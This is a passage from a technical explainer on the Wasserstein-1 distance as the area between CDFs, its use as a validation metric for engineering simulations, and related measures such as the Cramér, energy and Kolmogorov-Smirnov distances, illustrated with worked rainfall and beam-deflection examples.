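For two samples of k values each, the sorted plan gives the distance, and nearly all the work is in the sorting, which takes a number of steps proportional to k log k. For samples in several dimensions, Vauthier, Mérigot and Korba (2026), in *Highly Data Parallelizable Estimation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Cumulative Distribution Functions*, report that dedicated algorithms take on the order of k^2.5 log k steps. At 1,000 points per sample, the second expression is about 32,000 times the first. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, gave a higher figure for the general problem, above the cube of the sample size.

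Samples of unequal size have no matching ranks, but their CDFs still exist at every point. The steps are:

1. Pool the values of both samples and sort them.
2. In each gap between neighboring values, find F and G, the shares of each sample at or below the left end of the gap.
3. Multiply |F − G| by the width of the gap, and add up the products.

With the forecast values 1, 2, 6 and 10 and only three observations, 3, 5 and 8, the products are 1/4, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. They add up to 1.92, the same cost as the six moves in the previous section. The same method works for weighted forecasts if the shares in the second step are replaced by sums of weights. An ensemble member with twice the weight then has the same effect as two members with the same value.

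SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, follows these steps in its function `wasserstein_distance`. The function finds the shares by binary search in the sorted samples and divides the weights by their total, so a user can supply raw counts. In an example from the documentation, one distribution has weights 3 and 1 on the values 0 and 1, and the other has weights 2 and 2. Their CDFs are 0.75 and 0.5 between 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.25. The developers also test the code on some of the special cases above. Lu lists tests in which they shift a whole distribution and expect the size of the shift, or compare a distribution with a point mass at zero and expect the average absolute value.

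A histogram forecast gives the probability of each bin but not the distribution inside it, so the user has to choose one. The simplest choice puts each bin's probability at its midpoint. If both histograms have the same bins of width w, the distance is then w times the sum of |F − G| over the bin edges. Spreading the probability evenly inside each bin instead makes the CDFs straight lines between the edges. This gives the same distance unless the CDFs cross inside a bin, in which case the distance is smaller. Suppose we sort the running example into bins from 0 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 12 mm, with values on an edge going into the higher bin. The forecast's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the observations' are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Among the bin edges, the CDFs differ only at 4 mm, by 1/4, so the distance is 4 × 1/4 = 1.0 mm by either method, compared with 1.75 mm for the original values.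 Moving a value to the midpoint of its bin changes it by at most half a bin width, so by the triangle inequality, doing this to both sides changes the distance by at most one bin width, here 4 mm.

Histograms are also easy to enter wrongly. SciPy's function takes values as its first two arguments and probabilities as its third and fourth. A user who enters the two lists of probabilities first gets the distance between two samples of probabilities. In the binned example, both lists contain 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in some order, so the function returns 0.

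A forecast may also be a continuous distribution, such as a normal curve. Between two neighboring observations, the CDF of the observations is constant at some level i/k while the forecast's CDF rises, so the two cross at most once, at the forecast's quantile for the level i/k. We can split the interval at that point and integrate each piece exactly. *Distribution-free testing of linear type* (2026) gives a closed form for the result whenever the forecast's quantile function and the antiderivative of its CDF both have one. For example, if a forecast spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 10 mm and the observations are 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, the area between the CDFs is 0.45 from 0 to 3, 0.10 from 3 to 4, 0.05 from 4 to 5, 0.325 from 5 to 8 and 0.20 from 8 to 10. Between 5 and 8, the curves cross at 7.5, where the forecast's CDF reaches 3/4. The total is 1.125 mm, so this vague forecast is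 closer to the observations than the four-value forecast is.

The area formula also lets us estimate W1 without sorting. We choose a threshold at random in the range that contains all the values, count the share of each sample at or below it, and multiply the absolute difference between the shares by the length of the range. The average of many such results approaches W1. Vauthier and colleagues note that each count takes time proportional to the sample size, and that counts from separate parts of the data can be added together. Several weather services could therefore compare their pooled records without exchanging individual readings. Sampling thresholds adds random error, which shrinks as more thresholds are used.

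### Why the identity fails in several dimensions

Suppose a rainfall forecast for two stations gives probability 1/2 to no rain at either station and probability 1/2 to 1 mm at both. In the observations, exactly one station gets 1 mm, each of them half the time. If we plot the two stations' rainfall as a point in the plane, the forecast's probability is on two opposite corners of a square and the observations' is on the other two. Every move from a forecast corner to an observed corner has length 1 mm, so W1 is 1 mm.

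The joint CDF at (a, b) is the probability that the first station gets at most a and the second at most b. The two joint CDFs differ by 1/2 when a and b are both at least 0 and below 1, and agree everywhere else. The volume between them is therefore 1/2 square millimeter. Measured in tenths of a millimeter, the distance is 10 and the volume is 50, so no general formula can equate the two.

Part of the proof carries over to the plane, with lines in place of thresholds, because the distance between two points is π/2 times the average, over all directions, of the distance between their projections onto a line in that direction. For each direction, the argument on the real line shows that the projected cost of any coupling is at least W1 between the projected distributions. Averaging over directions and multiplying by π/2 gives a lower bound on the cost of every coupling, which for the two stations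 is 2 − √2, or about 0.59 mm.

The step in which a single coupling reaches the bound fails, because that coupling would have to be optimal in every direction at once, and the order of the points changes with the direction. Along the first station's rainfall axis, the optimal coupling moves the probability of no rain at either station to the corner where only the second station gets rain, because the first station's value then stays the same. Along the second station's axis, the optimal coupling moves that probability to the corner where only the first station gets rain. The average of the projected distances, without the factor π/2, is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which Vauthier and colleagues describe as a widely used alternative to W1 that takes much less computation in many dimensions.

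Abdellatif and colleagues discuss an exception in which W1 is the sum of the one-dimensional distances for the separate coordinates. This holds if both distributions have the same copula, meaning the same dependence between the coordinates, and the distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates. The two stations show why the shared copula matters. Each station has the same distribution in the forecast and in the observations, so the sum of the separate distances is zero, but W1 is positive because the stations are wet together in the forecast and never in the observations.

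SciPy 1.13.0 added a separate function for several dimensions, `wasserstein_distance_nd`. It solves the dual problem, a linear program in which a contractor chooses prices. The implementation Lu describes has one price for each point in either sample and one constraint for each pair of points from different samples, so two samples of 1,000 points give 2,000 prices and a million constraints.

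## The area validation metric for simulation models

An engineer who simulates how far a beam bends under a load has to specify the stiffness of the material, which varies from beam to beam. Engineers usually draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and run the model on each draw, which gives a distribution for the deflection. Validation measures how well this distribution agrees with laboratory measurements, which may come from ten beams or only one. It differs from verification, which checks that the software meets its specification, and from calibration, which adjusts the model to fit the data better.

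In *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Oberkampf and Ferson (2007) wanted to express the mismatch between a simulation model and measurements as a number in the units of the measured quantity, even with only one measurement and one run. They object that comparing the means ignores everything else about the distributions. A hypothesis test expresses the mismatch as a probability, so an engineer does not learn how many millimeters the model is off. Bayesian methods concentrate on updating the model's parameters and assume that the form of the model is correct.

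Ferson, Oberkampf and Lev Ginzburg developed the area metric for a challenge problem in which several teams judged whether a heated device met a regulatory requirement. *Thermal challenge problem*, by Hills, Dowding and Swiler, reports that every approach predicted the device would fail the requirement, but that the estimated probabilities of failure differed by an order of magnitude.

### What the inventors asked of a metric

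Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the mismatch between a model and measurements by the area between the model's CDF and the empirical CDF. They note that this area is the Wasserstein distance. In one of their examples, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at both ends. A single measurement of 4 gives an area of 2, its distance from the mean. Eight measurements between about 2.2 and 3.2 give an area of almost 0.6.

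They list several properties that make the area suitable:

- It involves no judgments or tuning parameters, so everyone who has the same data gets the same number.
- For a single predicted number and a single measurement, it is their absolute difference.
- It has the units of the measured quantity.
- It reflects the whole distribution, without reacting too strongly to small discrepancies in the tails.
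- It has no upper bound, so a wildly wrong prediction can have an arbitrarily large area.
- It is a metric in the mathematical sense whenever it is finite.

The area fully satisfies the properties concerning single numbers, units, bounds and the metric axioms. It is objective only after the analyst has chosen a scale. The area between a prediction of 10 mm and a measurement of 20 mm is the same as that between 100 mm and 110 mm, but on a logarithmic scale the first area is more than seven times as large. Moving a share p of the probability by a distance D changes the area by at most p × D, so small errors in the tails have little effect. However, one faulty reading among ten that is off by 50 mm can change the area by 5 mm.

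The area may not reflect the whole distribution, because it equals the difference between the means when the CDFs do not cross. This became the main objection to the metric.

Ferson and colleagues also considered using the differences between randomly drawn predictions and measurements. The distribution of these differences depends on how predictions and measurements vary together, which a model that predicts only a distribution does not specify. Their example is a weather model that reverses the seasons. Its distribution of temperatures over the year is exactly right, but the correlation between its daily predictions and the measurements is close to −1. They attribute this failure to the daily predictions, and argue that the good result would be justified for a model that predicted only the yearly distribution.

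### Probability boxes

In engineering, aleatory uncertainty is random variation, such as the differences between beams. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, for example about a fixed quantity that nobody has measured. Ferson and colleagues represent epistemic uncertainty by an interval, with no probabilities for the values inside it. A probability box, or p-box, combines both kinds of uncertainty in a left and a right CDF that enclose all the CDFs compatible with the available knowledge.

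Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, built such a box for the stress in the walls of storage tanks. They drew 50 sets of values for the inputs known only to lie within intervals. For each set, they ran the model 200 times with random draws of the other inputs to get one CDF. The outer edges of the 50 CDFs form the box.

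The measurements can form a box too, because every instrument has limited accuracy. To compare two boxes, Ferson and colleagues start from two intervals and take the shortest distance between them, which is zero if they overlap. If a model predicts 30% and the measurement is between 35% and 75%, the mismatch is 5 percentage points. For boxes, they apply this rule at every x to the intervals of possible probabilities and integrate:

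∫ Δ([F_R(x), F_L(x)], [S_R(x), S_L(x)]) dx,

where F is the prediction, S is the data, L and R mark the left and right edges, and Δ is the shortest distance between two intervals. The result is the smallest area between any CDF in one box and any CDF in the other.

Suppose the four observations 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm are each accurate only to within 1 mm. The true values then lie between 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 6, and 7 and 9 mm. The forecast values 1, 2, 6 and 10 mm are at distances of 1, 1, 0 and 1 mm from these intervals, so the mismatch is 0.75 mm, compared with 1.75 mm for exact readings. If the readings are accurate only to within 2 mm, the mismatch is zero.

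Oberkampf and Ferson stress that a value of zero means there is no evidence of disagreement, not that agreement is perfect. A vague model can also reach zero, since a sufficiently wide box overlaps any data. Ferson and colleagues accept this because they regard accuracy and precision as separate qualities, and they suggest measuring precision by the breadth of the box. A mismatch between boxes is therefore of little use unless the analyst also reports the breadth.

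The measure for boxes is no longer a metric, because it can be zero for boxes that differ. It also violates the triangle inequality, so it is not even a pseudometric for intervals, although Ferson and colleagues suggest that it is. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6 are 4 apart, but both touch the interval from 1 to 5 and so are at distance 0 from it. Ferson and colleagues discuss three alternatives, which give quite different results in the example with readings accurate to within 1 mm.

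| Measure | Definition | Value (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | smallest area between a CDF in one box and a CDF in the other | 0.75 |
| Range of areas | smallest and largest such area | 0.75 to 2.50 |
| Pompeiu's distance | largest area from a CDF in either box to the nearest CDF in the other | 2.50 |
| Double metric | area between the left edges, and area between the right edges | 1.75 and 1.75 |

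The largest area is hard to compute in general. Taking the worst reading for each forecast value separately would give 2.75 mm, but this would require a second-lowest reading of 5 and a third-lowest of 4, which is impossible. Pompeiu's distance and the double metric are still metrics, but they are zero only if the prediction is exactly as imprecise as the data. Ferson and colleagues consider this too strict and expect the shortest distance to be the most useful. The Python library PyUncertainNumber has functions for the area between samples and between boxes, and for the double metric.

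### Pooling unlike experiments

Engineers often have one measurement from each of many experiments, and the model predicts a different distribution for each. Ferson and colleagues combine the measurements by replacing each measurement X_i with u_i = F_i(X_i), where F_i is the predicted CDF for that experiment. If each measurement comes from its predicted distribution and the CDFs are continuous, the u_i are uniform between 0 and 1 by the probability integral transform. The area between the empirical CDF of the u_i and the diagonal, which is the uniform CDF, summarizes the mismatch between the model and the data across all the experiments.

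For example, suppose a model predicts a deflection with mean 10 mm and standard deviation 1 mm, and a temperature with mean 300 °C and standard deviation 20 °C, both normally distributed. A measured deflection of 11 mm is 1 standard deviation above the mean, so its u is 0.841. A measured temperature of 290 °C is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, so its u is 0.309. The area between the empirical distribution function of these two u values and the uniform distribution function on [0, 1] is 0.137.

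This number has no units, but we can transform the values of u back to a physical scale through the quantile function of any one prediction. On the deflection scale, the two measurements become 11 mm and 9.5 mm, and the area between their empirical CDF and the predicted CDF is 0.51 mm. On the temperature scale, the corresponding area is 10.3 °C. The analyst chooses the scale, which weakens the claim that the metric involves no judgment.

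Pooling also makes the metric bounded, since the area between the CDF of the u_i and the diagonal never exceeds 1/2. For the predicted deflection, measurements of 15 mm and 50 mm both give a u of almost exactly 1, although they are 5 mm and 40 mm from the predicted mean.

Errors in different experiments can also cancel. If the measurements in one experiment are spread evenly over the lower half of the predicted distribution, and those in another over the upper half, the pooled values are uniform and the area approaches zero as measurements accumulate, even though the model predicts too much in the first experiment and too little in the second. Pooling also fails to detect vague predictions. The climatological forecaster, who always issues the long-run distribution, produces uniform values, as the ideal forecaster does. Pooling does detect the sign-biased forecaster, whose u_i pile up near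 0 and 1.

Choudhary and colleagues used pooling to obtain stress data for the tanks from field tests that had measured only the displacement of the walls. They converted the displacements to stresses with a simplified model, took the u-values for five locations in each of two tests, and transformed the ten values back to the stress at one location under one set of conditions. This method assumes that the uncertain inputs affect the five locations in a correlated way. Five values from one test of one tank also contain less information than five independent tests.

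*Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL*, a 2026 study of a particle detector, pools in the same way but measures the result differently. It transforms each data point with its own predicted CDF and takes the largest vertical gap between the empirical CDF of the transformed values and the diagonal, which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. To compare two ordinary CDFs, it also uses the area between them, under the name Wasserstein-1.

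### How a gap in the means hides the shape

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, object that the area soon stops reflecting the shape of the distributions as their means move apart. Suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the simulation gives a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. If the simulated mean is 1.2, the area is 0.291, well above the difference of 0.2 between the means. If the simulated mean is 2, the area is 1.0001. With the correct standard deviation of 0.2, it would be exactly 1, so a standard deviation 2.5 times the correct value adds only 0.0001 to the area.

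For two normal distributions whose means differ by m and whose standard deviations differ by s, the share of the area due to the difference in spread depends only on m/s. It is about 14% at m = s and below 1% at m = 2s. Eça and colleagues express the difference between the means as a fraction of the measured mean, and conclude that even small differences hide the shape. That fraction can mislead because it depends on where the scale has its zero. A difference of 10 °C is half of a mean of 20 °C but about 3% of the same mean in kelvins, while m/s is the same on both scales.

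They also recomputed a well-known example from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In ASME's *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation* (2012), the model predicts how far the tip of a hollow, tapered beam moves when one end is fixed and a uniform load rests on half its length. Tests on ten nominally identical beams gave a mean deflection of −15.36 mm with a standard deviation of 0.568 mm. The simulation gave a mean of −14.1 mm and a standard deviation of 0.65 mm. ASME reports an area of 1.3 mm, which is the difference between the means (1.26 mm) after rounding.

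Eça and colleagues replaced the ten measurements with a fitted normal distribution, and replaced the simulated distribution with its mean. Every combination of the original and replaced versions gave an area between 1.260 and 1.265 mm, so by this metric a single deterministic run did as well as a full simulation of the variation between beams. Eça and colleagues concluded that the area "cannot be an appropriate metric" for validating stochastic simulations, and titled the journal version *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises* (2022).

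The difference between the means is only 8.2% of the measured mean, but it is 2.2 times the standard deviation of the measurements. Under the fitted normal distribution, only about 1.3% of beams would bend as little as the average simulated beam. The area equals the difference between the means because the two normal distribution functions cross only at −24.1 mm, where both probabilities are practically zero.

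This may be a defect for some uses of the area, but the area correctly measures the size of the error. By the dual formula, it is the largest error in expected loss for any loss that changes by at most one unit per millimeter. When the curves do not cross, a loss proportional to the deflection reaches that maximum, so a wrong spread cannot increase it.

The error in the mean also matters more than the error in the spread for the probability of a large deflection. In the fitted distributions, 2.2% of real beams bend by more than 16.5 mm, but only about 0.01% of simulated beams do. Correcting only the simulated standard deviation lowers the simulated percentage further, while correcting the mean raises it to 4.0%.

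The objection is stronger for the single run. It has the same area as the full simulation, but once its mean was corrected, it would predict that no beam bends by more than 16.5 mm. An engineer cannot tell from the area alone which model would be useful after such a correction.

### Adding the shape back

Eça and colleagues propose shifting the simulated distribution so that its mean equals the measured mean, computing the area that remains, and adding the absolute difference between the means. For the normal distributions with standard deviations 0.2 and 0.5, the remaining area is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.239, so their measure is 0.439 when the simulated mean is 1.2 and 1.239 when it is 2. For the beam, their measure distinguishes the models that the area does not distinguish.

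| Measurements | Simulation | Area (mm) | Area after the shift (mm) | New measure (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten values | normal | 1.260 | 0.068 | 1.328 |
| ten values | single run | 1.260 | 0.370 | 1.630 |
| normal | normal | 1.265 | 0.066 | 1.326 |
| normal | single run | 1.265 | 0.453 | 1.713 |

The new measure has the properties that Ferson and colleagues asked for. It is in physical units, has no upper bound and equals the absolute difference when comparing two single numbers. It is also a metric, since the difference between the means and the area after the shift both obey the triangle inequality, and they are both zero at once only if the distributions are the same.

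Its relation to the Wasserstein distance follows from the triangle inequality. Let F be the simulated distribution, F′ the shifted one and G the distribution of the measurements. The distance from F to F′ is the difference between the means, m, so

W1(F, G) ≤ m + W1(F′, G).

The right side is the new measure, so the new measure is never smaller than W1. Since W1(F′, G) ≤ m + W1(F, G) and m is at most W1(F, G), the new measure is at most 3 × W1(F, G).

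The new measure can be almost 3 times W1. Suppose every measurement is 0 mm, and the simulation gives 0 mm in 99% of runs and 100 mm in the remaining 1%. W1 is 1 mm, and so is the difference between the means. The shift moves the 99% of correct runs to −1 mm and the others to 99 mm, so the area after the shift is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 mm, and the new measure is 1 + 1.98 = 2.98 mm. A simulation that always gives 1.5 mm has a value of 1.5 mm on both measures. The first simulation, which is usually right, therefore has the smaller area, but the second, which is always wrong by 1.5 mm, has the smaller value on the new measure.

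Shifting helps if the engineer can find and remove a constant error, since the remaining area then shows how good the corrected model would be. If the error comes from a few bad runs, the shift makes the good ones worse. Reporting the difference between the means and the area after the shift separately, which Eça and colleagues also mention, avoids this problem because the reader can see where the total comes from. Shift and spread can also be separated in a way that keeps the total equal to W1.

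### From a mismatch to a margin

Engineers usually validate a model to predict something they have not tested. Oberkampf and Ferson treat the area d as an uncertainty about the form of the model, extrapolate it to the conditions of interest, and add it to the prediction as an interval. If those conditions are the same as the tested ones, an area of 1.75 mm adds a margin of 1.75 mm on each side of the prediction.

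This margin is the same in both directions, although errors often lie mostly in one. *Advanced UQ and V&V Procedures applied to Thermal-Mechanical Response and Weld Failure* (Romero, Black and colleagues, 2015) compares predictions with tests in which heated canisters burst at a weld. One damage criterion predicted failure pressures that were too low at both the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile, and another predicted pressures that were too high at both. Only the low predictions err on the safe side. Romero and colleagues argue that comparing percentiles is more informative than a single integrated mismatch, particularly for safety margins.

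Ian Voyles and Christopher Roy's modified area validation metric keeps the two directions separate. Let d⁺ be the area where the measurements are larger than the simulation, and d⁻ the area where they are smaller. With a safety factor S, the correction to the prediction runs

from (1 − S)/2 × d⁺ − (1 + S)/2 × d⁻ to (1 + S)/2 × d⁺ − (1 − S)/2 × d⁻.

The length of this interval is S times the total area, and its midpoint is half the difference between the means. Choudhary and colleagues use S = 1.25 + 3.3/k^(1/3) for k measurements, which gives 4.55 for one measurement, 2.78 for ten and 1.96 for a hundred. In the rainfall example, d⁺ is 1.00, d⁻ is 0.75 and S is 3.33 for four measurements, so the correction runs from −2.79 to +3.04 mm. The interval is longer than the plain margin of one area on each side for up to 85 measurements, and shorter for more.

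Direction matters most when all the errors go one way. If there are very many measurements and each is 2 mm above the simulation, the correction runs from −0.25 to +2.25 mm, while the plain margin runs from −2 to +2 mm. Voyles and Roy also gave a version that bases the safety factor on confidence intervals, which show how precisely a small sample determines a quantity.

For the storage tanks, d⁺ was 2,210 pounds per square inch (psi) and d⁻ only 20.7 psi, so the simulated stresses were almost always too low. The correction extended the prediction by roughly 2,000 psi downward and 4,000 psi upward. After adding an even larger allowance for numerical error, Choudhary and colleagues found a probability of failure between 0 and 0.0034. They judged the tanks unsafe because the upper bound exceeded the limit of 0.001.

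Such margins can be tested only where the truth is known. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019), used detailed flow simulations of an aircraft wing section as artificial measurements and a much simpler theory as the model. It compared the original area metric, the modified metric with confidence intervals, ASME's standard method for fluid dynamics and a Bayesian correction. It judged each method by how tightly it enclosed the true lift and moment, both where data existed and where they did not. The modified metric generally did best with few data or large extrapolations, while the Bayesian correction did best with many data covering the conditions of interest. The evidence comes from one kind of flow and one simplified model, but the pattern is plausible because the shape of a Bayesian correction has to come from the data.

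A margin of one area on each side of the prediction does not contain every distribution at that distance from it. Suppose the model predicts exactly 10 mm and the area d is 1 mm, so the margin runs from 9 to 11 mm. A distribution with probability 1/5 at 5 mm and 4/5 at 10 mm is also 1 mm from the prediction, but 5 mm is far outside the margin. To get a box that contains all such distributions, we find, for each x, the largest probability that a distribution at distance d can have at or below x. For a prediction of exactly 10 mm, this is d/(10 − x) for values of x up to 10 − d.

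Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*, build boxes of this kind around the predictions of machine learning models. They estimate how the area between prediction and data grows with distance from the training data, then take the envelope of all distributions within that area. On eight benchmark datasets, the boxes contained all the test observations, even far from the training data. But the boxes were so wide that full coverage is weak evidence of good predictions. For ordinary test data, their breadth ranged from 0.69 to 235 times the range that holds the middle 90% of the data, and it exceeded that range for all but one dataset.

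### Engineering standards and recent work

ASME continues to include the area metric as one option among several. It reaffirmed the document with the beam example in 2022. ASME's *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification in Verification and Validation* (2022), which also uses a tapered beam as an example, presents the area metric alongside a metric for the means and an "error metric." It also announced a new edition for 2026. Both documents were still listed in ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* of March 2026.

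A separate standard on metrics may settle more. *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, an undated conference abstract by Harrison and Cannon from Lockheed Martin, describes it as almost complete, under the number 10.30, but the March 2026 list does not include it. Harrison and Cannon want engineers to report how much a metric improved and whether it is below an acceptable level, instead of writing that "the data looks similar".

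*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) examines digital twins, which are simulations that receive data from the machine they represent. The data cover only the conditions in which the machine operates, and engineers cannot choose when a situation will recur, but the paper concludes that established validation methods still work. It also mentions, as a further option, a metric based on the area between probability densities. Unlike the area between CDFs, this area is never more than 2, and it equals 2 whenever the distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are.

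In other engineering fields, the metric is called the Wasserstein distance. *A Bayesian Adaptive Spectral Surrogate Model for Efficient Probabilistic Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses it to compare the true values of a slow power grid calculation with the values predicted by a fast substitute. It also reports the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the CDFs. In the rainfall example, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1/2. Multiplying all the values by 1,000 would leave it unchanged but make the area 1,000 times larger.

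## Squaring the difference: the Cramér distance and its relatives

A forecast that is always 1 mm too high and a forecast that is right except for a 1% chance of an extra 100 mm are both 1 mm from the truth under W1. The gap between the CDFs is 1 across 1 mm for the first forecast and 0.01 across 100 mm for the second, so the two areas are equal. If we square the gap before integrating, the first forecast still gives 1 mm, but the second gives only 0.01 mm.

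### Powers of the gap

For any p of at least 1, let

l_p(F, G) = (∫ |F(x) − G(x)|^p dx)^(1/p).

At p = 1, l_p is the area between the CDFs, so l_1 = W1. At higher orders the two distances differ because W_p raises the lengths of the horizontal slices between the curves, which are the distances that probability moves, to the power p, while l_p does the same to the heights of the vertical slices. As p grows, W_p approaches the longest move in the sorted plan and l_p approaches the largest vertical gap between the CDFs. For forecasts of 1, 2, 6 and 10 mm and observations of 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, these limits are 2 mm and 1/2.

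The Cramér distance is the square of l_2:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the Cramér distance the integrated quadratic distance. It becomes the CRPS when one distribution is a point mass. In the running example, the gap between the distribution functions is 1/4 over a total length of 5 mm and 1/2 over 1 mm, so integrating the squared gap gives a Cramér distance of 5/16 + 1/4 = 0.5625 mm.

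The Cramér distance has the same unit as x, because probabilities have no unit. Converting the values from meters to millimeters multiplies the distance by 1,000 but multiplies l_2 by only about 32, because l_2 is then in square roots of millimeters. The Cramér distance between two point masses is the distance between their values, as engineers wanted for their validation metric.

The Cramér distance is not a metric, however, because it violates the triangle inequality. The point masses at 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but each is only 1/4 from the distribution that gives both values probability 1/2, and these two distances add up to 1/2. The square root l_2 satisfies the inequality, and in this example the two distances become 1/2 each and add up to 1. Since (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), the Cramér distance between two distributions is at most twice the sum of their Cramér distances to any third,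 with equality in this example.

### An average distance minus two spreads

We can also calculate the Cramér distance from expected distances between random draws. Let X and X′ be independent draws from F, and Y and Y′ independent draws from G. If all the means are finite,

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|.

As in the proof of the area formula, an expected distance is the integral over all thresholds t of the probability that t separates the two draws. A threshold t separates X and Y with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F) = F + G − 2FG, where F and G stand for F(t) and G(t). It separates X and X′ with probability 2F(1 − F), half of which is F − F². Likewise, half the probability for Y and Y′ is G − G². Subtracting both halves leaves

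F + G − 2FG − F + F² − G + G² = (F − G)²,

and integrating over t gives the identity.

The expected distance E|X − X′| between two independent draws from the same distribution is its Gini mean difference, a measure of spread. In the running example, E|X − Y| is 3.5 mm under the independent coupling, and the Gini mean differences are 3.875 mm for the forecast and 2 mm for the observations. Subtracting half of each Gini mean difference from E|X − Y| gives 3.5 − 1.9375 − 1 = 0.5625 mm, as before.

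Independent draws can pick the same value twice, and these pairs must stay in the average. If we left them out and divided by 4 × 3 instead of 4 × 4, the result would be −0.42 mm. In *Energy statistics*, Székely and Rizzo (2013) keep such pairs partly because the result then cannot be negative.

The identity also shows how the Cramér distance is related to W1. Ramdas and colleagues connect the two through couplings that minimize λ times the average distance between paired values, minus the entropy, which measures how widely a coupling spreads its probability over pairs of values. When λ is 0, the best coupling is the independent one, and as λ grows, it approaches the coupling with the smallest average distance. For each λ, take the average distance under the best coupling of F with G, then subtract half the average distance for F coupled with itself and half that for G coupled with itself.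 With independent couplings, the result is the Cramér distance, 0.5625 mm. With the couplings that minimize average distance, the two subtracted terms are 0 and the result is W1, 1.75 mm.

Twice the Cramér distance is known as the energy distance, but the name is also used for the square root of that quantity, which is a metric. Gábor Székely introduced the idea in lectures in 1984 and 1985 and named it after Newton's potential energy, which also depends on the distances between objects. Székely and Rizzo (2013) use the name for 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|, while Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, use it for the square root. SciPy's function `energy_distance` also returns the square root. In the running example it returns about 1.06, and squaring and halving this gives the Cramér distance, 0.5625.

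In several dimensions this relation no longer holds. In the example of two rainfall stations, with the forecast and the observations on opposite pairs of corners of a square, half the energy distance, without the root, is 1 − √2/2, or about 0.29 mm. The integral of the squared difference between the joint CDFs is 1/4 square millimeter. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees leaves the distances between points, and therefore the energy distance, unchanged, but it makes the integral infinite. After the rotation, the forecast and the observations have different distributions of a single coordinate, so the gap between their joint CDFs continues forever in the direction of the other coordinate.

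### The largest gap and the choice of weights

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, sup |F(x) − G(x)|, is the largest gap between the two distribution functions. It is the largest error a forecast makes in the probability of staying at or below any threshold. The distance between forecasts of exactly 8.99 mm and 9.01 mm is 1, although their W1 distance is only 0.02 mm.

The largest gap between the two distribution functions has no unit and lies between 0 and 1. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) notes that it is unchanged by any increasing one-to-one transformation of the line. An analyst therefore gets the same value from measurements in millimeters as from their logarithms, but that value does not show how far off the forecast was.

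A user who cares about some thresholds more than others can put a weight w(x) inside the integral of the Cramér distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues allow any non-negative weight with a finite total. For a farmer who only worries about heavy rain, we might set the weight to 1 between 8 and 20 mm and 0 elsewhere. Only the gap of 1/4 between 8 and 10 mm then counts, so the weighted distance is 0.125 mm. This distance cannot distinguish two forecasts that differ only below 8 mm.

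The Cramér-von Mises criterion weights by probability instead of length:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dF(x).

Székely and Rizzo trace the unweighted distance to a 1928 paper by Harald Cramér and explain why statisticians changed it for testing. In a test of whether a sample could have come from F, the critical value for Cramér's integral depends on F. With the weight dF(x), the same table of critical values works for every continuous F.

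The change makes the criterion insensitive to distance. Suppose a forecast spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 10 mm. With observations of 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, the Cramér distance is 0.183 mm and the Cramér-von Mises criterion is 0.0183. If the last observation is 100 mm instead of 8 mm, the Cramér distance rises to 5.83 mm, but the criterion rises only to 0.0208. The criterion would also be 0.0208 if the last observation were 10 mm or 1,000 mm, because the forecast gives no probability to values above 10 mm.

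Using the forecast as the weight can also mislead us when we rank forecasts. A forecast of exactly 1,000 mm puts all the weight at 1,000, where the forecast and observed CDFs are both 1, so the criterion is 0, the best possible value. Testers avoid this problem because they fix a continuous F in advance.

The Anderson-Darling criterion divides the squared gap by F(1 − F), which gives more weight to the tails. Székely and Rizzo point out that for a normal distribution, F(1 − F) has a shape similar to the density, so dividing by it nearly cancels the density in the criterion's integral, and the criterion behaves much like the Cramér distance. The match is only rough, since for a standard normal F the weight per unit of x rises from about 1.6 at the mean to 2.4 two standard deviations away.

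| Measure | Unit | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Area between the CDFs (W1) | mm | 1.75 |
| Cramér distance | mm | 0.5625 |
| Its square root, l_2 | √mm | 0.75 |
| Largest gap (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | none | 0.5 |
| Cramér-von Mises, weighted by the forecast | none | 0.078 |
| Cramér-von Mises, weighted by the observations | none | 0.047 |

### A small shift and a distant tail

Suppose the truth is a point mass and a forecast puts a share q of the probability at a distance D from it, with the rest at the true value. The gap between the distribution functions is then q on an interval of length D, so W1 is qD, the Cramér distance is q²D, W2 is √q × D and the largest gap is q. The table gives these values for two cases with the same W1, followed by a standard normal distribution shifted by different amounts.

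| Change | W1 | W2 | Cramér | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probability moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of the probability moves by 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
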